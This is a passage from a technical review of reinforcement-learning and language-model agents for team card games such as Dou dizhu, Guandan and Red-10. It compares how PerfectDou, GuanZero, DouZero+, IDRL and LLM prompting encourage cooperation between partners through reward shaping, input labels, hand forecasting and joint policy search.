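Here *l* is a scaling factor, which Yang and colleagues set to 50. The landlord's reward is twice a peasant's, as in the game's scoring. The program calculates the rewards after each round of play.

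In the paper's example, the landlord needs five more plays and the peasants need three and seven, so the peasants' advantage is 2. The landlord plays a combination that neither peasant can beat and then needs four more plays. The peasants' advantage falls to 1, so the landlord gains *l* and each peasant loses *l*/2.

Both peasants always receive the same reward, and of their two hands, only the one closer to finishing affects it. Suppose one peasant needs seven plays to finish and its partner needs three. The first peasant gains nothing directly by getting down to six, and loses nothing by breaking up a combination and going up to eight. If its low lead lets its partner get down to two, both peasants gain *l*/2.

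The reward is also higher for the right choice in the ending where Ann has played a king and has 3-3 left. Ann needs one more play, while Bo and the landlord need three each, so the peasants' advantage is 2. If Bo passes, Ann goes out, the advantage rises to 3, and each peasant gains *l*/2. If Bo plays the ace, Ann still needs one play, so Bo's progress brings no reward. The landlord then empties its hand, the advantage falls to −1, and each peasant loses 1.5*l*. A reward for Bo's own progress would have been higher for playing the ace than for passing.

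Yang and colleagues write that their reward can encourage the peasants to cooperate. It encourages help only when that help reduces the number of plays the nearer peasant needs, or stops the landlord from making progress. It can also discourage the nearer peasant from helping. Suppose Ann is the nearer peasant and needs three plays. If she breaks up a pair to lead a low card to Bo, she still needs three, whereas playing the pair would have left her with two.

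*N* also doesn't measure how hard the cards are to play. A hand of 3 and 4 and a hand of 2 and red joker both need two plays, although the second is far stronger.

### A critic that sees every hand

PerfectDou is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, and uses two networks for each seat. The policy network chooses moves based on what the player can see. The value network, or critic, estimates the game's outcome. Training makes a move more likely if it leads to a better result than the critic estimated.

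The program uses the critic only during training, so Yang and colleagues gave the critic access to the other players' hands and the number of plays each of them needs. They expected this to help the agents learn to coordinate.

In the earlier example of Ann's hidden straight, Bo's pass wins 80 per cent of games if Ann has the straight and 30 per cent if she has six odd cards, while his ace wins 55 per cent either way. If Bo currently chooses each play half the time, a critic given Ann's hand estimates the peasants' chance of winning at 67.5 per cent with the straight and 42.5 per cent with the odd cards. The win rate from passing is therefore 12.5 points above the critic's estimate with the straight and 12.5 points below it with the odd cards.

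When Ann has the straight in 40 per cent of such deals, these differences average 0.4 × 12.5 − 0.6 × 12.5 = −2.5 points. A critic that cannot see her hand predicts a 52.5 per cent chance of winning in every deal, and passing wins 50 per cent of the time on average, so the average difference is again −2.5 points. Bo learns to play the ace with either critic. The critic that sees Ann's hand removes some of the luck of the deal from each comparison without changing the average, so Bo can learn this from fewer games.

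### What each part contributed

Yang and colleagues trained four versions for a billion steps each and played them against a DouZero model trained for about ten billion steps. Each match used 100,000 deals.

| Version | Win rate against DouZero | Points per game |
|---|---|---|
| PerfectDou | 52.4% | 0.014 |
| Critic cannot see other hands | 48.6% | −0.057 |
| No reward for progress | 54.0% | −0.201 |
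| Neither feature | 34.6% | −0.709 |

Removing PerfectDou's reward for progress raised its win rate slightly but lowered its score by 0.215 points per game. Yang and colleagues explain that without this reward the agents risked losing points in order to win games.

Removing both features lowered the win rate by almost 18 points, far more than expected from removing each one alone. This is probably because each feature can partly replace the other. The reward for progress depends on all three hands, so it brings hidden information into training even when the critic cannot see the cards.

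PerfectDou's more detailed description of the visible cards does not explain its lead over DouZero. Yang and colleagues gave DouZero the same description and trained it for a billion steps, and PerfectDou still won 73.1 per cent of games against it. Against an ordinary DouZero with equal training, PerfectDou won 73.2 per cent.

None of these versions rewarded each peasant for its own progress, so the experiments do not show whether counting only the hand of the peasant closer to running out of cards improved teamwork.

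### Did PerfectDou's peasants cooperate better?

After 2.5 billion steps, PerfectDou won 54.3 per cent of games against DouZero and gained 0.143 points per game, over 10,000 deals each played from both sides. In a larger test, with 100,000 deals for each combination of programs, replacing DouZero's peasants with PerfectDou's raised the peasants' win rate by about 6 percentage points, while replacing DouZero's landlord raised the landlord's win rate by only about 2.6. DouZero's lead over DeltaDou had been about equal in the two roles, so PerfectDou's larger improvement as the peasants could reflect better teamwork.

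Yang and colleagues also paired one peasant from each program, so matched and mixed pairs can be compared as described earlier. The table shows the peasants' win rates.

| Landlord | Two DouZero peasants | One of each | Two PerfectDou peasants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerfectDou | 54.8% | 57.6% | 61.1% |
| DouZero | 57.9% | 60.5% | 63.7% |

They conclude that PerfectDou cooperates better with its teammate than DouZero does. But against PerfectDou's landlord, replacing one DouZero peasant with PerfectDou adds 2.8 points, and replacing the other adds 3.5. Against DouZero's landlord, the gains are 2.6 and 3.2. In both cases the second gain is not much larger than the first, as it would be if the partners' shared habits mattered a great deal.

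Most of the improvement therefore remains when the partner comes from the other program. PerfectDou's peasants may manage their own cards better, or they may help in ways that any sensible partner can use. The small extra gain is uncertain because Yang and colleagues give one figure for the mixed pair without separating its two seating orders.

PerfectDou's peasants also allowed the landlord less control. PerfectDou's landlord held the lead for 10.5 rounds per game against them and 13.0 against DouZero's peasants. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to cooperation and to peasants using more bombs, although only the peasant who plays after the landlord used bombs more often. Even a peasant who cared only about going out first would want to take the lead from the landlord.

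PerfectDou won 62.5 per cent of 1,260 games against skilled human players. Each game had one person and two agents, so in some games the person and an agent were peasants together. But Yang and colleagues combine these games with those in which the person was the landlord, so the figure doesn't show how well the agents worked with a human partner.

### The weaknesses found in DouZero

Yang and colleagues describe several positions where they prefer PerfectDou's choice to DouZero's. In three of them, DouZero mismanages its own hand. In the first, it starts with a straight and keeps a pair of threes, which can never beat another pair. In the second, it plays a straight to beat the landlord and leaves itself with a hand of single cards. In the third, it splits its two jokers to beat a 2 when the landlord still has eight cards, while PerfectDou keeps them together.

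In one position that does involve a teammate, a peasant has played a pair of tens. DouZero passes, while PerfectDou plays a pair of queens. The landlord's lowest pair is also queens, so the landlord could play it after DouZero's pass but not after PerfectDou's queens. Counting passes as cooperation would favour DouZero here, although Yang and colleagues think it made the worse choice. They do not report how often each choice wins, so the example is clearer evidence of a difference in style than of a mistake.

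Zha and colleagues reported that DouZero won 76.4 per cent of games against RHCP, the rule-based program that takes no account of a partner. In Yang and colleagues' tournament, the public version of DouZero won only about 45 per cent of games against RHCP-v2, though it finished slightly ahead on points. The large gains over RHCP given earlier may therefore not hold for the public version.

### RARSMSDou

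*RARSMSDou* (2023) describes another Dou dizhu program that combines PPO with a reward given during the game, called "relative advantage reward shaping with minimum splits". A hand is split into playable combinations, and fewer splits mean fewer plays to finish. As in PerfectDou, the critic has access to the hidden cards during training.

The program also simplifies the choice of moves. Its policy network has 309 options, of which 189 are specific moves and 120 are broader categories. When the policy network picks a category, a second network trained by deep Monte Carlo chooses the exact move. *AlphaDou* also describes this approach.

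After 30 days of training, RARSMSDou won 58.2 per cent of games against DouZero and gained 0.414 points per game. These results cannot be attributed to the reward alone, because the program also differs from DouZero in its critic, its learning method and the way it chooses moves.

The reward's stated purpose is to guide PPO when the final reward comes late. *An Improved Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning For Complex Imperfect-Information Card Games* (Luo, 2025) likewise presents relative advantage reward shaping as a way to improve PPO's performance. Neither describes it as a reward for helping a teammate. A reward for finishing in fewer plays encourages a player to help its partner only if the player also gains when the partner makes progress. If each peasant's reward counted only its own hand, Bo would gain from playing the ace on Ann's king.

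### Extra rewards that do not change the best play

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without changing an agent's best policy. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, to represent how promising it looks. When a move leads to a new situation *s*′, the agent receives an extra reward of

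*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the agent gains when its situation improves and pays the gain back if the situation gets worse again.

Adding a potential-based reward doesn't change the best policy for a single agent, whatever potential the designer chooses, as long as the final situation in a game that ends has a potential of zero. Other kinds of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer can make further assumptions about the task, according to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the result to several learners by proving that potential-based rewards leave the Nash equilibria unchanged.

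The extra rewards that follow a move show why. With γ = 1, their total from situation *s*₀ to the end of the game is

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(*s*ₙ)] = Φ(end) − Φ(*s*₀).

All the potentials in between cancel. If Φ(end) is zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), whichever move the player makes in *s*₀. Every Q-value in that situation therefore shifts by the same amount:

*Q*new(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*).

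Suppose Bo's situation has a potential of 0.4 when Ann's king is on the table. The value of passing falls from +1 to 0.6 and the value of playing the ace falls from −1 to −1.4, so passing is still ahead by 2. Deep Monte Carlo learns from the average of full-game rewards, as Zha and colleagues explain, so the extra rewards give it no new information about which move is better.

A potential based on hidden cards could still make learning less noisy. The shift would vary from deal to deal, but its average would be the same for each of Bo's moves because Bo cannot base a move on hidden cards. If the potential is high in deals that favour the peasants, subtracting it removes some of the luck of the deal, much as PerfectDou's critic does.

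Shaping can help more when a method learns from intermediate estimates, as the SARSA version of DouZero did. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based rewards produce the same updates as using the potential to set a learner's initial Q-values. A well-chosen potential thus gives the learner useful estimates before it has seen many results.

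PerfectDou learns from stretches of eight moves per player. If a stretch stops before the end of the game, training relies on the critic's estimate of what follows. The rewards for progress can provide some guidance while that estimate is still poor.

Potential-based rewards preserve bad equilibria as well as good ones. In the feed-and-save example, the pair would still have the same two equilibria, worth 0.6 and 0.9. But if the rewards led Ann to save her card more than half the time early in training, Bo would do better by feeding, and the pair could reach 0.9. A poorly chosen potential could instead lead Ann to discard.

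Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* reports that shaping can improve the final joint policy of several learners. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* explains that shaping can do this without changing the equilibria because it changes how the agents explore. The study tested shaping in KeepAway, a simulated football task, with rewards that encouraged teammates to keep their distance or take on particular roles.

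Designing a useful potential normally requires knowledge of the game. Tumer and colleagues avoided this by using the second term of the difference reward, described earlier, as the potential.

PerfectDou's reward fits the formula except that its potential is not zero at the end of the game. Yang and colleagues use γ = 1, and a peasant's potential is 0.5 × *l* × Adv. When the peasants win, Adv equals the number of plays the landlord still needs. When they lose, it is minus the number that the peasant closer to finishing still needs. The rewards therefore include a bonus for winning by a wide margin and a penalty for losing by a wide margin.

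That bonus can give a higher average reward to a strategy that wins less often. Suppose the peasants win 60 per cent of games with strategy A and 55 per cent with strategy B. When they win, the landlord is two plays from finishing under A and five under B. When they lose, the peasant closer to finishing still needs two plays under either strategy. With *l* = 1 and final rewards of +1 and −1, A averages 0.2 from results and 0.2 from the margin, for a total of 0.4. B averages 0.1 from results and 0.925 from the margin, for a total of 1.025.

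In the last stage of training, Yang and colleagues removed the rewards for progress and used only points as the reward. The agents could benefit from the early guidance without still being rewarded for wide margins at the end.

### Why a bonus for passing can backfire

A designer who thinks peasants beat their partner's cards too often might give them a bonus for passing. Suppose that in some situation passing wins 50 per cent of games and beating the card wins 55 per cent. With rewards of +1 and −1, the expected reward is 0 for passing and 0.1 for beating the card. Any bonus above 0.1 gives passing the higher expected reward, so the agent learns to pass and the team loses five percentage points of win rate. More training reinforces this choice.

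A smaller bonus still causes mistakes. At 0.04, it encourages every wrong pass that lowers the win rate by less than two percentage points. It may also correct some cases where the network undervalues a good pass, but the team benefits overall only if those corrections raise the win rate more than the new mistakes lower it.

The bonuses can also add up over a game. A peasant that collects three extra passing bonuses of 0.04 gains 0.12, the same reward it would gain by raising its win rate by six percentage points. It may therefore delay winning to collect them.

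If only the player who passes receives the bonus, the peasants no longer have the same reward. Bo might pass for the bonus even when this lowers Ann's expected reward. Giving both peasants the bonus would keep their rewards the same, but they could still gain by passing too often.

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to added rewards that were not differences in potential. A permanent bonus for passing has the same fault. To make it safe, the designer would have to subtract an equal amount later in the game, but deep Monte Carlo would then have no added reason to pass. GuanZero's behaviour encoding instead marks cooperative moves in the network's inputs, without adding a reward for them.

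### Incentives for agents with conflicting interests

Some researchers try to encourage cooperation by having agents reward and penalise one another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, DRIVE, for agents that each pursue their own reward.

After each step, an agent whose outcome was at least as good as expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward so far in the current round of training and sends back the difference. With two agents, the first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. An agent with several neighbours uses the lowest difference.

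In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a defector gets 5 and the cooperator it exploits gets 0. If the cooperator's average is also 0, the difference is 0 − 5 = −5. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5. Rewards do not change when both players make the same choice and their averages match their current rewards, so an agent now faces these payoffs:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
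|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| Agent defects | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does.

DRIVE still works if the designer multiplies all the payoffs by ten, because the differences grow by the same factor. An older method, MATE, has agents exchange a fixed amount of reward. That amount must be at least 1 with the original payoffs and at least 10 with the multiplied ones.

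Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE makes cooperation the better choice in the general prisoner's dilemma. They also report that DRIVE sustained cooperation in more complex games while the rewards changed. The proof is about the agents' incentives and does not guarantee that they will learn to cooperate.

Peasants with a team reward have no such conflict for DRIVE to remove. Their rewards stay the same if neither peasant sends its reward, or if both do, because the adjustments cancel. But if their networks predict different outcomes, only one may send its reward, and DRIVE can then make equal rewards unequal. For example, if both peasants receive +1 for winning after 30 steps and no earlier reward, each has an average reward of about 0.03 per step. When only one sends its reward, the sender's reward falls to 0.03 and its partner's rises to 1.97.

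DRIVE would not help the pair stuck in the worse equilibrium of the feed-and-save example either. Neither player is exploiting the other, and transferring reward between them would not lead them to the better equilibrium.

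## Changing what the network is told

Rewarding helping moves can teach agents to make too many of them. A designer can instead keep the reward the same and change the network's inputs, so that the network has less to infer when distinguishing a good pass from a bad one. GuanZero adds labels for three behaviours. Other programs add a prediction of another player's cards or, in a game with secret teams, of which players are on the same team.

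### GuanZero's labels

Yanggong and colleagues call the three behaviours cooperating, dwarfing and assisting. The network receives three numbers for each behaviour, one equal to 1 and the other two equal to 0. The first number is 1 if the behaviour is impossible, the second is 1 if the player chooses it, and the third is 1 if the player refuses it.

| Behaviour | When it is possible | How a player chooses it |
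|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | The teammate has just played, the opponent in between did not beat the play, and the player can | By passing |
| Dwarfing | The player leads and has a combination with more cards than the smaller of the opponents' hands | By leading such a combination |
| Assisting | The player leads and has a combination with fewer cards than the teammate's hand, and not of the highest rank | By leading such a combination |

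Cooperating usually gives the teammate the next lead. Dwarfing makes it hard for an opponent with few cards to answer. For example, a player with three cards cannot beat a five-card play, because even the smallest bomb takes four. Assisting means leading something small enough for the teammate to answer.

One of the GuanZero hands described earlier shows how the labels work for a pass. A player holds both kinds of joker. Its partner has just played a level card, and the next opponent has passed. Only a joker can beat the level card, so the player has three legal moves.

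| Candidate move | Cooperating | Dwarfing | Assisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Black joker | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red joker | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The player is not leading, so dwarfing and assisting are impossible whatever it does. The network estimates a Q-value for each row, and in this game the program passed. Yanggong and colleagues list the labels among the inputs that describe the situation, but whether the player chooses or refuses to do either depends on the move, so the program presumably recalculates the labels for each candidate move.

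In the other hand, a player holding twelve cards leads, and their partner holds four. Leading the 2, the player's lowest card, counts as choosing to assist (0, 1, 0), because one card is fewer than four. Leading three tens and two queens counts as refusing (0, 0, 1), because five is more than four. Dwarfing is impossible because both opponents have more than ten cards and no combination in Guandan is larger than ten.

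Leading the pair of queens would get the same assisting label as leading the 2, although far fewer hands can beat the queens. The label only separates small plays from large ones, so the network still has to learn that a low card is easier to beat than a high one.

The assisting label is also less useful at the start of a round, when the teammate has 27 cards, so almost every lead counts as assisting. When the teammate has one card left, no lead can count as assisting under the published definition, because no combination has fewer than one card. The definition therefore excludes the ending in which Bo should lead his 3 to Ann. This may be a mistake, since Yanggong and colleagues give a teammate going out on a single card as a reason why assisting is useful.

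### Why a label can help without a reward

GuanZero gives no reward for cooperating, dwarfing or assisting. Its Q-values estimate the final result, so once the network has learned properly, a pass that loses games has a low Q-value however it is labelled.

The labels also add no new information, because a program can calculate them from the player's hand, the last few actions, the number of cards each player has left and the candidate move, all of which GuanZero's network already receives. The best play is therefore the same with or without them, but a network may learn it sooner if it doesn't have to learn the categories too.

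Suppose 75 per cent of a player's passes are forced, because the player can't beat the last play, and the team wins 40 per cent of those games. The other 25 per cent are voluntary passes on a teammate's card, and the team wins 60 per cent of those games. A network that hasn't yet learned to distinguish the two kinds of pass estimates a 45 per cent chance of winning after either. If beating the teammate's card wins 55 per cent of games, the network will beat it, even though passing would win more often. The cooperating label separates forced from voluntary passes, so the network can correct this mistake after fewer games.

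The label doesn't show whether a particular pass is wise, because passing to a partner with a hopeless hand gets the same three numbers as passing to one who is about to go out. The label also doesn't remove a bad equilibrium. In the feed-and-save example, it could mark Bo's low lead as assistance, but the lead would still fail as long as Ann kept discarding the card she needed to answer it.

### GuanZero's results

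Yanggong and colleagues tested GuanZero against a program that chose legal moves at random, a rule-based program that had won a Chinese Guandan competition, and a learning program they built with DouZero's method. Two copies of GuanZero played as partners in each match. After 1,000 single rounds, the teams swapped seats and played the same deals again.

| Opponent | GuanZero as team A | GuanZero as team B |
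|---|---|---|
| Random | 99% | 97% |
| Rule-based champion | 82% | 81% |
| DouZero-based | 75% | 77% |

The margin of error on 75 per cent over 1,000 rounds is just under three percentage points, so GuanZero was clearly stronger than the DouZero-based agents. Yanggong and colleagues attribute this advantage to the behaviour labels, but they don't report retraining GuanZero with only the nine label inputs removed, which they would need to do to test that explanation. They also don't list the DouZero-based agents' inputs or say how many games those agents trained on, so another difference between the programs could account for some of the gap.

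The GuanZero paper measures the agent's cooperating rate, which is how often a player who could beat its teammate's recent play passes instead. This rate settled well above the roughly 33 per cent for random agents. The paper doesn't give a rate for the DouZero-based agents, so it's unclear whether the labels made GuanZero pass more often than it otherwise would have.

Random play is also a weak standard for cooperation. A random player with two ways to beat a card passes one time in three because passing is one of its three legal moves. In the hand with the jokers, even a selfish player might pass to save a joker for later. It would be better to compare how often GuanZero passes on a teammate's card with how often it passes in similar positions on an opponent's. If it passed 70 per cent of the time on a teammate's card and 40 per cent on an opponent's, the difference would show that it took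 account of who played the card.

A higher rate isn't necessarily better either, and Yanggong and colleagues note that it need not rise with the win rate. In one of the DouZero games described earlier, a peasant won the game for both peasants by repeatedly beating its partner's cards.

The dwarfing rate fluctuated more during training than the cooperating rate and took longer to settle. Yanggong and colleagues attribute this to chances to dwarf being rarer, which gives the agents fewer examples to learn from. The assisting rate followed a similar pattern.

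The researchers chose all three behaviours by hand, based on what experienced players know about Guandan, and they acknowledge that this makes the method hard to transfer to other games. They hope to automate the choice. Until then, the network gets this help only with the kinds of teamwork they thought of in advance.

### Forecasting the next player's hand

GuanZero's labels summarise what a player can already see. *DouZero+* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) instead gave DouZero an estimate of cards the player cannot see. At each turn, a second network predicts the next player's hand. For each rank, it estimates the probability that this player has no cards, one card, two cards and so on, and the program rules out numbers that the unseen cards make impossible.

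The simulator tracks every hand, so the program can compare each forecast with the actual cards during training. This gives the forecasting network far more detailed feedback than a win or a loss, because each turn provides the correct number of cards for all fifteen ranks. The program adds the forecast to the inputs of the network that chooses the move, and both networks train at the same time. Unlike PerfectDou's critic, the forecasting network is also used during play.

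In the seating used earlier, Ann's network forecasts the landlord's hand, the landlord's network forecasts Bo's, and Bo's network forecasts Ann's. Only Bo, who plays after the landlord, gets a direct forecast of his partner's cards.

Ann can estimate Bo's hand by subtraction, because she knows which cards are unseen. If two aces are unseen and the landlord has a 70 per cent chance of holding both, Bo has a 70 per cent chance of holding neither. But her network has to learn to make this calculation.

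The forecast would work well in the earlier example, where Ann has either a 4 and a straight or six odd cards. Those two hands differ by one card, a 9 in the first and a 5 in the second. If the forecast gives Ann a two-thirds chance of holding a 9, she has the same chance of holding the straight, and Bo should pass. In most cases the forecast is less useful because it treats each rank separately. It can give the chance that Ann has each card of a straight, but not the chance that she has all five.

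### What DouZero+ gained

Zhao and colleagues first checked whether the information would help by giving the network the next player's real hand. They trained this version on points and regularly tested it against the published DouZero, over 10,000 games each time. It outscored ordinary DouZero in both roles, and the improvement was clearer for the peasants. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the peasants used the information both to play cards the landlord could not beat and to cooperate better.

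The test cannot separate those two uses. In a three-player game, showing a player one hidden hand reveals the other by subtraction, so each peasant learned the landlord's cards as well as its partner's. An experiment in Guandan, a four-player game, could separate them, because a researcher could reveal the partner's hand and still leave each opponent's hand uncertain.

When the program was given forecasts instead of the real hand, it at first did worse than DouZero, probably because it had more inputs to learn from. It later overtook DouZero, again mainly because the peasants did better. Zhao and colleagues show these results only as curves, without a table of final scores.

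They also added a "coach", a network that estimates the landlord's chance of winning from the three starting hands. If the estimate is too high or too low, the program skips the deal and draws another. The limits start wide and tighten during training, so the agents spend more time on balanced games.

The coach improved results more than the forecasts did, and it also helped the peasants more than the landlord. This weakens the case that forecasting improved teamwork in particular. The coach provides no information about a partner's cards during play, so the peasants can gain more than the landlord without such information. The coach and the forecasts together did slightly better than the coach alone.

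Zhao and colleagues entered the combined program on Botzone, where it stayed in the top five and held first place for several months, while DouZero ranked about 20th. The ranking reflects the combined effect of both additions. Programs on Botzone also averaged fewer than ten rated games a day, which is few for a game with so much luck.

In *DouRD*, Sun and Zhang (2026) later found smaller differences when they played DouZero+ and their own retrained copy of DouZero against the published DouZero, with 10,000 games in each role.

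| Program | Win rate as peasants | Points as peasants | Win rate as landlord | Points as landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained DouZero | 52.2% | +0.094 | 45.8% | −0.199 |
| DouZero+ | 52.9% | +0.192 | 46.9% | −0.123 |

DouZero+ gained about 0.10 points per game as the peasants and 0.08 as the landlord. The gains in win rate are small enough to be due to chance. The gains in points are also less certain than Sun and Zhang report. They give margins of error of about 0.015, but every game is worth at least one point to the winner, so the margin over 10,000 games is at least 0.02. Their results don't confirm that forecasting helps mainly the peasants.

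### Different networks for the landlord and the peasants

DouZero's three networks all have the same design. Sun and Zhang asked whether the peasants would do better with a different one. They kept the inputs but replaced the LSTM that processes recent moves with one of four attention mechanisms, which learn to give more weight to the most useful parts of the input. They tested each design against the published DouZero, both as the landlord and as the peasants.

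| Component for recent moves | Win rate as peasants | Win rate as landlord |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 51.8% | 45.8% |
| CBAM | 56.6% | 43.5% |
| SE | 54.1% | 42.9% |
| ECA | 53.6% | 42.6% |
| Self-attention | 51.2% | 42.1% |

(The LSTM row is the retrained DouZero again. The paper gives its win rate as the peasants as 52.2 per cent in one place and 51.8 in another.)

CBAM, which weights both the features of each move and the rounds in which the moves occurred, raised the peasants' win rate by 4.8 points. The confidence intervals for the CBAM and LSTM peasants do not overlap, so luck in the test games is unlikely to explain the difference. Landlords with any of the four attention mechanisms won less often than the LSTM landlord.

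Sun and Zhang suggest that the landlord needs to follow the sequence of play, while the peasants rely more on picking out key details of the current position. Their final program, DouRD, therefore uses CBAM for the peasants and keeps the LSTM for the landlord. Against DouZero, it won 56.6 per cent of games as the peasants and 45.2 per cent as the landlord, an average of about 51 per cent. Sun and Zhang call this a significant improvement in both roles, but the landlord's result is slightly below the retrained DouZero's.

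CBAM was expected to help the peasants infer the landlord's cards and coordinate against the landlord. But the experiments changed both peasants together and did not measure helping moves or test pairs in which only one peasant was changed, so the gain may not come from teamwork.

### When players do not know their teammates

All players know which side they are on in Dou dizhu and Guandan, but they have to work it out in Red-10, a related four-player game. Each player gets 13 cards from an ordinary pack. Whoever holds a red ten belongs to the landlord team, and the others are peasants. The first player to run out of cards wins for their whole team.

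A player with one red ten does not know which other player holds the second. A player with neither knows even less, because one opponent may hold both and be playing alone against three. One player holds both in 12/51 of deals, about 24 per cent. Even an agent rewarded for its team's success might therefore fail to help a teammate because it has mistaken the teammate for an opponent.

*Classifying Ambiguous Identities in Hidden-Role Stochastic Games with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes IDRL, a program built for this problem. Its "relation network" uses the player's cards and the record of play to estimate the chance that each other player is a teammate. During training, the network learns from the true teams.

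A second network, the "danger network", learns to estimate what fraction of the game has passed. IDRL treats another player as a teammate if the relation network's estimate is higher than this fraction. It would therefore cooperate with a player who had an estimated 50 per cent chance of being a teammate a fifth of the way through the game, but compete with the same player four fifths of the way through.

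The threshold measures time rather than the cost of a mistake, although Han and colleagues describe it as a measure of risk. After IDRL sorts the players into teammates and opponents, it chooses among sets of policies already trained by deep Monte Carlo for different team arrangements.

The relation network's estimates are sensible when the evidence is clear. When a player puts down a red ten, the network of the player holding the other red ten quickly identifies the teammate with near certainty. With less evidence, the network tends to rate the next player in turn as a less likely teammate than the previous one. The next player covers the agent's cards more often than anyone else does, which can look hostile even when that player is a teammate.

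Han and colleagues compared two programs at a time by giving one a single seat and the other the remaining three, then swapping them. IDRL won 54.8 per cent of games against MFRL, another multi-agent learning method, and 71.9 per cent against an adapted DouZero.

The second figure is probably a poor measure of the benefit of identifying teammates. IDRL won 72.1 per cent against agents that moved at random, so the adapted DouZero did about as badly as random play. When Han and colleagues removed IDRL's identification networks, the full program won the same 71.9 per cent against the reduced one. Both weaker programs may have had other faults besides not knowing their teammates.

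The danger network had a smaller effect. IDRL won between 53.4 and 54.7 per cent of games against versions with a fixed threshold. Against MFRL, it won 54.8 per cent when the two landlords sat next to each other, but only 47.8 per cent when they sat opposite each other.

### Language models that infer a partner's hand

A language model can write down its guesses about the other players before it chooses a move. Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, tested whether this helped seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no special training for the game. Two copies of the same model played as partners without communicating.

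The researchers compared three kinds of prompt. In the first, they asked the model only to plan its move. In the second, they also asked it to infer from earlier plays what cards its teammate and opponents might hold. In the third, they added the question of what the other players might believe about the model's own hand.

Even when the language models had more than 20 legal moves to choose from, they always chose one of the first seven listed. Yim and colleagues therefore used values learned by DanZero to select the five most promising moves, and the language models chose among those.

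A team won 4 points on a deal if its players finished first and second, 2 if first and third, and 1 if first and last. The other team lost the same number of points. The table shows the average score over 40 games against DanZero+, a successor to DanZero.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the move | −3.40 | −2.97 |
| Infer the other hands | −3.27 | −3.14 |
| Infer the other hands and players' beliefs | −3.00 | −0.88 |

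All seven models lost by less with the third prompt than with the first, which would be unlikely if the prompt made no difference. GPT-4's improvement of about two points is also large for 40 games. Yim and colleagues say GPT-4 came close to DanZero+, but it still lost clearly, by 0.88 points per game. The other models lost by an average of 2.8 to 4 points with every prompt.

Yim and colleagues don't report how a program that always played DanZero's first choice would have done, so it is hard to tell how much of the skill came from the language models. Such a program might have beaten every language model in the test. Without the list of five moves, GPT-3.5 lost all its games to DanZero+ by the maximum 4 points, whichever prompt it used. Still without the list, asking it to infer other hands raised its average score against random players from −0.60 to +2.24, but lowered it against a rule-based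 program from −1.80 to −3.00.

One printed example shows the appeal of this method and its weakness. A teammate with eight cards left has played a pair of nines, which the model can beat with a pair of aces. The model passes and explains that playing the aces would take the lead from a teammate who might finish first. GuanZero would label this pass as cooperating.

The opponent who plays next has two cards left and could go out if they are a pair of tens or higher. According to the model's text, this danger can be dismissed because the opponent did not answer an earlier pair of fours. In the game record, the opponent did answer it, with a pair of eights. The pass may still have been right, but the reason given for it was false.

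Other work with language models focuses less on the partner. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) describes a Dou dizhu model trained to list likely moves, predict how opponents would respond, and then choose one. In *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025), the Dou dizhu prompt states that the peasants work together and lists the other two players' cards as one set, so the model has to infer which of them its partner holds.

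*LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) measured help to a partner more directly. It tested how well four language models, given different prompts, could help a rule-based player win a game in which some cards make an opponent skip a turn or draw extra cards. Three combinations of model and prompt improved that player's results, but only the largest model's gain was statistically significant. Help in UNO comes mainly from these special cards, so a model can help without working out what its partner holds.

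## Training and searching for the team as a whole

Labels and forecasts give each player better inputs, but each network still learns its best reply to its partner's current strategy. A pair stuck in a suboptimal equilibrium needs a method that evaluates changes to both strategies together.

### Changing both strategies at once

A program could try every combination of changes and re-evaluate the whole game each time, but this takes too long in all but the smallest games. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, introduced Joint Policy Search (JPS), which works out the effect of a joint change from only the decisions that changed. Each game state *h* contributes

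ρ(*h*) = π′(*h*) × [Σ σ′(*h*, *a*) *v*(*ha*) − *v*(*h*)].

Here π′(*h*) is the probability of reaching *h* under the new strategies, and σ′(*h*, *a*) is the new probability of choosing move *a* there. Under the old strategies, the team's expected reward is *v*(*h*) from *h* and *v*(*ha*) after move *a*. The contribution is zero wherever the player's strategy stays the same, and the contributions add up to the exact change in the team's expected reward.

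The feed-and-save example shows why this helps. Ann discards her middling card, Bo plays his own hand, and they win 60 per cent of games. Suppose JPS evaluates a joint change in which Ann saves and Bo feeds. At Ann's decision, saving is worth 0.5 if Bo keeps his old strategy, compared with 0.6 for discarding, so her change contributes −0.1. At Bo's decision, Ann has already saved the card, so feeding is worth 0.9, compared with 0.5 for his old choice, and his change contributes +0.4. The total is +0.3, the full gain from 0.6 to 0.9.

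A search that changed one strategy at a time would reject both changes.

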